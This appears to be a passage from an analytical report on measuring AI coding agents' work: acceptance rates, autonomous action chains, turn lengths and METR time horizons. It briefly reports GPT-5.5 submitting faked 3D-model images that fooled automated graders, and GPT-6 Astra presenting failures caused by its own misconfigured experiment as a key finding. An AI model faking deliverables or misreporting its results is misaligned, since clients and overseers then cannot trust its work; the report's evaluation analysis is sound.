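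The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI models. The automated graders ranked the agents in roughly the right order, but they overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. For one job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and 新智元 notes that only a grader who opened the 3D model could detect the fakery. A manager who lets a second AI model approve finished work could be misled in the same way.

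The 15.8% score measures how often a strong agent satisfies a client across a broad mix of digital work. It is not an estimate for a team that writes web applications, because software is only one part of the index and many of the projects require graphical programs that a coding agent rarely uses.

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first but had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Another agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but then had trouble with the footnotes.

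Epoch later turned this into a regular test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. For each task they wrote a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

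An agent that does well on average can still make a serious mistake. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Hong and colleagues caught the error because they knew what a sound experiment would look like. If no one had reviewed the work, the false finding could have ended up in a report.

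*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer round of tests with the same overall result. None of the six models tested in November met the standard for employees on any task. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Agents can do more than 0% of Epoch's work. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. When testers remove the tasks that agents can do, the acceptance rate on the rest will stay near zero however much work agents take over.

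### Ratings by models in place of trials

Because no one can run thousands of trials in every occupation, *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The models judged how much of each task an agent could do with the technology of October 2026, but no agent attempted any of the tasks.

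The models rated the tasks on a four-level scale. They gave 25.9% of tasks the lowest rating, at which an agent has no meaningful role, and 24.1% the next, at which a person does the work with step-by-step help. The most common rating, at 47.6%, was partial delegation, which means that an agent can do large parts of the task but a person must still perform an essential step, or review and correct the work. Only 2.4% of tasks reached full delegation, where a person assigns the task and accepts the result. This definition of full delegation is close to the glance standard, because a task that needs a proper review counts as partial delegation.

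The 2.4% depends heavily on the rules and the raters. The two models disagreed on 32.5% of the tasks, and in those cases Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower rating. A group of people also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and put 50 of them (17%) at the top level. The models had placed 42 of those 50 one level lower, so the main disagreement was over whether someone still had to check the result. Engineers faced the same ambiguity when Anthropic asked what they could "fully delegate". The human ratings are also an imperfect reference, because one of the two researchers led the group and nobody recorded who rated which task.

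The wording of the instructions also changed the answers. With a default prompt describing Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, its average rating on the same 1,500 tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.53 on a scale of 0 to 3.

With tasks weighted by importance and frequency, the models rated all of the work of database designers and administrators as at least partly delegable to agents, but only 6.4% as fully delegable. They rated full delegation as most likely for tasks they estimated would take a person about 12 minutes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that longer tasks tend to include a decision or a sign-off, and one such step rules out full delegation.

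### Why the shares differ

Arranged by what counted as success, the results run from zero to more than 90%.

| Standard of acceptance | Source | Who judged | Did a person steer the work? | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone merged the pull request | Amplifying | Whoever merged it | Unknown | 43–92%, depending on the agent |
| The session at least partly did what the user wanted | Anthropic | A model | Yes | 77% for novices, 91–92% for others |
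| The session did what the user wanted, with hard evidence | Anthropic | A model | Yes | 15% for novices, 28–33% for others |
| The patch passed the tests | METR | Automated tests | No | About 56%, average of five models |
| A maintainer would merge the patch as delivered | METR | Maintainers | No | About 21%, average of five models |
| A client would accept the project | Center for AI Safety | Human evaluators | No | 15.8% for the best model |
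| The work met every requirement for an employee | Hong | Epoch AI | No | No tasks |
| An agent could finish the task, with a person only accepting the result | Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Two models | No trial took place | 2.4% |

Several of these numbers fall in the 0–20% range that most of the surveyed Anthropic engineers chose. But they come from different tasks and, in most cases, much newer models, so they don't confirm the survey.

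Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. Developers decide which work to give an agent and which results to put in a pull request, so easy cases are overrepresented. By contrast, the freelance index includes jobs that nobody would normally give a coding agent, and Epoch removed a task that a model had mastered. Researchers can also choose tasks that favor the agents. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, but only on text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes much of the work in the freelance index.

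Agents also lack information that the people who usually do the work have. A regular contributor to scikit-learn knows which conventions its maintainers care about, and a freelancer can normally ask the client what the brief meant. In *The Delegation Divide*, the most common barrier for professionals was lack of access, since 64.2% of their work, by weight, depended on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. A company can remove some of these obstacles by writing down its conventions and connecting the agent to the right systems, so it could accept more of the agent's work without a better model. But context is not always enough. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still produced a cluttered chart.

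An agent's score can depend as much on how strict the grader is as on how good the work is, so the same agent could score low with maintainers and high with automated graders. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, while automated graders accepted two to three times as many freelance projects as people did.

Finally, an all-or-nothing standard fails a whole project for one small fault. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its average rubric score is 80%, but it meets all ten on only 0.8¹⁰ of projects, or about 11%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the actual share would be higher. In the maintainer study, when METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted share rose from about 21% to about 32%. The extra patches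 might save a developer time, but someone would have to finish them.

A team can measure its own acceptance rate by borrowing METR's design. It would randomly sample tasks its engineers have already finished, give an agent the same information the engineers had, and let it work without help. The team's usual reviewers would then judge the agent's changes alongside the engineers' changes, without knowing which were which. If they accepted the agent's work on 15 of 50 tasks, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 43%. That range is wide, but the estimate would apply to the team's own code and reviewers, and to a model it could use.

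## Counting how many actions an agent takes without human input

In the same study as its staff survey, Anthropic measured how many tool calls Claude Code makes in a row without human input. It analyzed 200,000 transcripts of employees' sessions from February and August 2025 and found the longest such chain in each. The average rose from 9.8 calls in February to 21.2 in August, an increase of 116%.

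Over the same six months, the average number of human turns, or messages from the user, fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8, as rated by Anthropic on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (expert work lasting weeks or months). Fixing Python import errors is typical of a 3.2, and building and tuning a caching system is typical of a 3.8.

Anthropic concluded that Claude was handling harder tasks with less oversight. That is plausible, but the change in tasks alone could explain some of the growth in chain length. The share of transcripts in which staff built new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share for design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. A new feature usually takes more edits and test runs than a small repair, so chains would have grown even if engineers had supervised each kind of task as closely as before. Comparing chain lengths for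 the same kind of task in both months would separate the two effects, but Anthropic did not publish those figures.

A chain also ends when the agent finishes the task, as it did after five calls in the login fix. Anthropic's summary describes Claude as completing about 10 actions, and later around 20, "before needing human input", but a chain's length doesn't show whether the agent needed help when it stopped.

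Fewer user messages are not always a sign of progress. In Cursor's June 2026 data on its cloud agents, about a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. People merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longer ones, so about 22% of one-turn conversations ended in a merged change, compared with at least 47% of the longer ones. Some one-turn conversations were probably questions that needed no code, but others may have been attempts that the user abandoned.

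### A doubling time from two months of data

If the longest chains grew exponentially from 9.8 to 21.2 actions in the 6 months between the samples, their doubling time was 6 ÷ log₂(21.2 ÷ 9.8), or about 5.4 months.

Two points aren't enough to establish that the growth was exponential, because many curves fit both. If the average longest chain had kept doubling every 5.4 months, it would have reached about 99 calls by August 2026. If it had grown steadily by 1.9 calls a month, it would have reached 44. If a single improvement to the model or the product caused the whole increase, the average could have stayed at 21.

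A single large improvement is plausible, since the February sample comes from an early stage of the product. In December 2025, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write shell commands and worked "for seconds or minutes at a time" (Willison, 2025).

Readers could also easily misdate these figures, because Anthropic published them in December 2025 and introduced them with the phrases "six months ago" and "now". Someone who took them to describe June and December would calculate the same doubling time but a lower forecast. Exponential growth from 21.2 calls in December 2025 gives about 59 calls in August 2026 instead of 99.

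### Average chains and longest chains

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions found that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average between October 2025 and April 2026. This is less than half the earlier figure of 21.2, but the difference does not establish a decline because the two figures measure different things. The later one averages over all prompts and covers Claude Code users in general, while the earlier one uses only the longest chain in each transcript and covers Anthropic's staff.

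The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a user sends three prompts, which lead to 4, 30 and 2 tool calls. For the second prompt, the agent changes a setting in 21 files, one at a time, and makes nine other calls to search the code and run tests. It could instead have written one script that changed all 21 files in a single call, which would have reduced the count for that prompt from 30 to 10.

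| How the agent edits the files | Calls per prompt | Mean | Median | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4, 30, 2 | 12 | 4 | 30 |
| With one script | 4, 10, 2 | 5.3 | 4 | 10 |

Using the script cuts the longest chain of actions without human input by two-thirds, even though the agent does the same work with no more supervision. A better model might choose the script more often, so chains could get shorter as models improve.

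The choice of tools can have a similar effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares several Claude Code settings on 45 difficult tasks with Claude Opus 5. One setting had no file-editing tools, so the model could edit files only through shell commands, and a single shell command can change many files. The model passed between 34 and 37 tasks in every setting. Two teams could therefore get similarly good results from the same model but record quite different numbers of tool calls.

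Real logs are as lopsided as the three-prompt example. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Requests set off an average of 10.8 tool calls, close to Anthropic's figure, but the median was two, and at least a quarter of requests set off none. By November 2026 the project's public collection had grown to about 665,000 passes through the agent loop, and the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, gives a lower mean and median. Because the collection had changed, the lower figures don't show that agents had become less autonomous.

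| Source and period | What it counts | Mean | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | Longest chain in each transcript | 21.2 | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Code users, October 2025 to April 2026 | Actions per prompt | About 10 | Not published | 2% of sessions average over 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues, September 2025 to June 2026 | Tool calls per request | 10.8 | 2 | 1% of requests exceed 113 |
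| SyFI TraceLab, later collection | Tool calls per request | 8.9 | 1 | 1% of requests exceed 95 |

In the TraceLab logs, agents take a mean of about 10 actions per prompt, but a typical prompt leads to one or two. A small number of very long chains pull up the mean.

The number of actions per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. In Anthropic's June 2026 study, a prompt set off about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones, and this gap appeared in every kind of work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-level expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Four steps compound to about 41% more actions, compared with a raw difference of 140%, so much of the raw gap seems to come from differences between the sessions other than expertise.

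Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. This comparison is better evidence than the action count alone that longer chains of actions go with more delegation.

Some commercial dashboards don't distinguish between a session and a chain. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* uses a threshold of 10 tool uses per session. A session with ten user prompts and one tool call after each would reach it, but the login fix would not, even though the agent could complete it from a single prompt. The median TraceLab session has more than 20 tool calls, so most of those sessions would pass. GitKraken recommends raising the score quickly by training staff to give Claude a goal and let it run, which might lengthen the chains without improving the work.

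### What counts as human input

Researchers also have to decide what interrupts a chain. In manual mode, the login fix triggers three permission prompts. If approvals don't count as human input, the fix is one chain of five calls. If they do, the longest chain is three calls, consisting of the first test run and the two file reads after it. Anthropic doesn't specify which rule it used in its account of the 2025 transcripts, so an average chain of 21.2 calls could include many calls that a person approved one by one.

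A person can also steer an agent by typing a correction while it works, which doesn't start a new chain. Zhu and colleagues count the next step as started by the tool rather than the user, so a run of tool-started steps may include human guidance.

The opposite error is to count automated messages as human input. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how Claude Code translated a mathematics textbook into a form that the proof checker Isabelle could verify. The log of the project's main phase contains 17,925 shell commands, 7,135 file edits and 4,962 file reads, or about 30,000 calls of these three kinds. It also contains 764 user messages, but 635 were automatic prompts for Claude to reread its instruction file. People wrote only 129, including 59 corrections. Claude therefore made an average of about 39 calls per user message, but about 233 per message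 written by a person.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) acknowledges that messages counted as human input may come from an agent, since one agent can start another and write its first prompt. A check of 100 messages from the study's most advanced user found none that were obviously misclassified as human.

Subagents record their actions separately from the main agent, so a researcher who counts only the main agent's record will see a shorter chain of actions even though the user has delegated more work. The size of this error depends on the user. Cursor reports that 81% of its power users used subagents on June 29, 2026, compared with 15% of users in its median band.

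Waiting can inflate an agent's action count, because each time the agent checks on what it is waiting for, it adds a call without doing more work. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a "goal mode" in Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and makes it check repeatedly while it waits. Of 3,808 sessions in the company's archive, the 52 that used this mode consumed half of all input tokens, the units of text that a model reads.

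Finally, chains of actions get longer when an agent can test its own work, because the tests give it something to keep working toward. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude made 92 to 177 passes through the agent loop on a task without a supplied test program. When the researchers supplied one, without giving Claude any more freedom, it made 212 to 968 passes and ran the tests 35 to 114 times.

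### How long turns last

Measuring time avoids the problem of one script replacing 21 calls. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic timed each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, and Anthropic reported it as about 42 minutes in February.

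The median turn length stayed near 45 seconds, varying only between 40 and 55, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The growth therefore occurred in about 1% of turns or fewer.

Turn duration depends partly on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, so the same work can take less time with the same amount of supervision. Subagents also shorten turns by working in parallel, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. The published durations combine all of these effects.

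Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides an analysis independent of Anthropic, based on 2026 Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. It reports a median turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The median is consistent with Anthropic's because Jellyfish Research counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one. The 99.9th percentile is higher than Anthropic's, possibly in part because Jellyfish Research did not separate automated runs from interactive ones.

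An agent can spend much of a long turn waiting. Jellyfish Research examined a small sample of its longest runs and found one agent that had spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another checked on something every 10 minutes and produced no output. The longest turns led to about 20 times as many commits per turn as the shortest 90%, but fewer commits per minute, because they lasted at least 94 minutes each and nearly all the others lasted under eight.

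The same is true of ordinary sessions. In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of total tool time. A company that speeds up its test suite will see shorter turns, even though its agents are doing just as much on their own.

### Demonstrations and total running time

Individual developers report much longer runs. Because they chose which runs to write about, their reports can show that a long run is possible, but not how often one succeeds.

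In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes a night when Claude Code agents built 11 features for his iPhone app in 14.6 hours. A managing session started a new agent for each feature, approved the agent's plan, and merged the result after two other models had reviewed it. The model was working for only 26% of the time. The rest went to tool calls, such as builds and tests in a phone simulator, and to agents waiting for their next message. A model 2.5 times as fast would have shortened the run by only about 2.3 hours if nothing else had changed.

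In November 2026, a developer writing as rulestack reported a single prompt that ran for 23 hours in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used about two-thirds of those tokens. A log of the main agent alone would miss most of this activity, and the token count doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

In Anthropic's June 2026 study, very long chains of actions were rare among ordinary users. About one session in 270 averaged more than 200 actions per prompt, and one in 2,300, or about 170 of the 400,000 sampled, averaged more than 500. The study excluded runs started by scripts and other programs, where long chains may be more common.

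Companies also publish total running time, which can grow without any agent working longer on its own. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours in total. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running all day. In the week before, 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran at least five agents at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time.

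These totals also include some waiting. Johnston and colleagues remove only gaps longer than 30 minutes from a turn, so an agent that waits 25 minutes for a test result counts as running the whole time. At the other extreme, about 40% of Codex turns in the same week used no external tool.

Requests have also grown larger. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request in May 2026 that a model estimated would have taken a person more than eight hours. OpenAI advises treating these estimates as a rough guide. The figure also doesn't show whether the agent completed the requests without help.

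The newest figures, from Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measure what OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents would cost at the prices outside customers pay. That cost can double because people run more agents, choose more expensive models or give the agents longer records to reread. The growth is strong evidence of heavier use, but it can't update the 5.4-month doubling time for chains of actions, because it doesn't measure how many actions an agent takes without human input.

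### Testing the deployment-overhang argument

Anthropic based its claim of a deployment overhang, meaning that models can work more autonomously than they do in practice, partly on turn durations. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasoned that it would have jumped with each release if better models alone had caused the growth, so the smooth rise suggests that users were gradually trusting existing models with more work.

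Anthropic's employees seemed to get better results from Claude Code while intervening less. In the company's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The smooth rise in Anthropic's chart could hide a jump for one model, because the chart shows a seven-day average for all models combined and people take time to switch to a new one. Jellyfish Research plotted two models separately. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For the newer Opus 4.7, it started lower, spiked above 150 minutes soon after release and settled near 90. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's own chart also shows a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out.

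Jellyfish Research suggests that people test the limits of a new model and then settle into a stable pattern. If so, there could still be some overhang, because users may need weeks to discover what a model can do. But new models would also lengthen the longest turns, at least for a while.

Changes in the user base can shift the 99.9th percentile of turn length even when nobody changes their habits. Suppose users produce a million turns a day and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all shorter than that, only one turn in 2,000 exceeds 45 minutes and the 99.9th percentile falls. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the decline after mid-January, when its user base doubled in about a month. It adds that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. The earlier rise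 may likewise partly reflect a larger share of turns from heavy users or more hobby projects in December.

The internal data avoid some of this problem because they come from one company's staff, but the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the number of interventions is an average over all sessions. The drop in interventions could therefore have come mainly from easy tasks. Anthropic also doesn't give the actual success rates, and a rise from 10% to 20% would mean something very different from a rise from 40% to 80%.

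The intervention counts are also not a continuation of the earlier decline in user messages. For August 2025, one analysis found 4.1 human turns per transcript and the other found 5.4 interventions per session, so they must differ in their definitions or samples. Joining them into a single series, from 6.2 in February to 3.3 in December, would mix two measures.

Claude itself judged whether the hardest tasks had succeeded. Automated graders that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects overstated success by different amounts for different models. If newer versions of Claude write more convincing reports of their own work, the measured success rate could rise faster than the real one. Even if the improvement was real, it may have come from better models, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during those months, in which case it would be evidence of growing capability rather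 than unused capability.

Anthropic also compared the 42-minute turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but cautioned that the two are not directly comparable. An agent that works several times faster than a person could finish a task that takes a person five hours within a 42-minute turn. The short median turn doesn't show how long an agent can work without input either, because answering a simple question in 45 seconds doesn't require more autonomy.

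In late 2025, the longest Claude Code turns got longer. Anthropic's employees also intervened less often, while Claude rated more of their hardest tasks as successful. Many users may well have been supervising more than they needed to, but these measurements can't show how many, or on which tasks.

A direct test could take tasks that users had supervised closely and have the same model redo them without human input. Reviewers would then judge both versions, using the kind of blind review METR used with maintainers. If they accepted the unsupervised work about as often as the supervised work, the model could have handled more autonomy than those users gave it. If they accepted it much less often, the supervision had been useful, even though it reduced the number of actions the model took without human input.

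## Estimating how reliability falls as tasks get longer

In August 2025, the longest chain in an average Claude Code session at Anthropic was about 21 tool calls, but that number doesn't measure how often the result was right. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

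An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 21-step task 81% of the time (0.99²¹). To complete the task 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make one mistake in roughly 2,100 steps.

| Success per step | Success over 21 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 81% | 37% | 69 |
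| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% | 1,386 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per action can work about ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Two models can therefore look equally good on single actions but perform very differently on a long task.

### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

Agents can succeed more often than the formula predicts if they notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and success over 21 steps rises from 81% to 98%. Mistakes are easier to catch and repair in software than in most other work, because a failed test or an error message shows that something is wrong. In the login fix, the fifth call reruns the tests, so it would probably expose a bad edit made in the fourth. Some mistakes, such as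 opening an irrelevant file, also do no harm.

Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because an early error can mislead them later. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each word. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Even models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the turns went on.

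To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy on a later turn. The model got the new sum wrong more often when the record contained more errors. Larger models lasted longer before failing but still showed this effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

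The adding task has no tests to run, so it shows how errors do harm when the model has no outside help in finding them. A coding agent is in a similar position when it misunderstands what the user wants and then writes tests based on that misunderstanding.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. METR measures success on whole tasks and defines a task's length as the time a human takes to complete it. The number of tool calls is a poor measure of length because one script can replace 21 separate edits, and some calls matter far more than others.

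### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. It also doesn't measure the number of tool calls.

METR starts by paying skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

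Next, an agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives p = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it gives p = 0.8.

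METR times people who have never seen the code before, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. A bug that an engineer could fix in 30 minutes in her own code base might be a two-hour task on METR's scale, so estimating the agent's chance of success from her 30 minutes could make it look too high.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some and fails every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models, with a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeding or all failing in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if each run were an independent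 draw from the fitted curve. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and rerunning it doesn't help on tasks it always fails.

### The half-life model and the 80% horizon

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applies the compounding formula to human time. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a task would take a person. Success then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the half-life is the 50% horizon:

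p = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Solving for t gives an 80% horizon of about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon of about 0.015 times. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should therefore succeed on 80% of tasks that are nearly four hours long.

In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people roughly 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only about one hour with an 80% success rate. The ratio of the second length to the first is about 0.08, while a constant failure rate per hour of task length would give 0.32.

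One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well and have a half-life of 100 hours, while the other half suit it badly and have a half-life of one hour. Each kind follows Ord's model exactly, but together they give a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 0.7 hours, a ratio of about 0.15. The agent's success rate drops below 80% early because it soon starts failing the badly suited tasks, then stays near 50% for hours because it keeps completing the others.

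The curve itself may also contribute. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR says that the curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model is no worse at easy tasks. Opus 4.6 did well on hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

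The two models disagree even more at higher success rates. This table extends both of them from the estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Required success rate | Task length under the half-life model | Task length on a logistic curve through 12 hours and one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 11 seconds |

Neither number in the bottom row is reliable enough to plan around, and a team that needs 99% reliability can't get a task length from METR's data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

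### METR's new tasks and the 3.6-month doubling time

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January update of the method, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already calls the expanded suite nearly saturated.

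The estimates became very imprecise because so few hard tasks were left. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and says she doesn't take the number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results METR published in November from a new task suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a human work week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizons are set at a 50% success rate, so a week-long horizon does not mean GPT-6 Astra can complete every week-long task. In the same evaluation, models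 were weaker on work that calls for judgment.

The doubling time depends on which tasks and models METR includes.

| Task suite and models | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
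| New suite, November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

Even the January update, which kept most of the old tasks, changed individual models' horizons substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The November horizons should therefore not be combined with the earlier ones as if they came from the same test.

A work week is longer than the 24 hours that Cotra gave in January as her median forecast for the end of 2026, but shorter than the 100 hours she guessed in March after seeing the result for Opus 4.6. However, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal, and someone who has never watched a person do a week-long task can easily misjudge its length by days.

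Cotra also questions whether the concept still works for tasks of several weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to share because one person has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a month-long project can often be split among several people. If agents could split work the same way, a model with an 80-hour horizon might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Errors would also compound, so someone or something would have to find and fix them before the agents built on them.

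### What the statistical critics found

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. When they let the data determine the shape of the relationship, difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the human times in METR's suite are experts' estimates rather than measured times.

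Their correction matters most for older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves nearly match METR's, so the criticism barely changes the estimates a team would use today. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the flat stretch could recur among longer tasks, where a doubled horizon would again mean less than it seems to.

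Errors in the human times affect estimates of current horizons more than they affect the doubling time. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, although it is often based on a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the confidence intervals of individual horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task many people fail is harder than it appears from the times of those who finished it.

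A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate were 40 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range matters less to a forecaster, since a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the latest doubling time, than to a manager deciding whether to hand over a 30-hour task this week.

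ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

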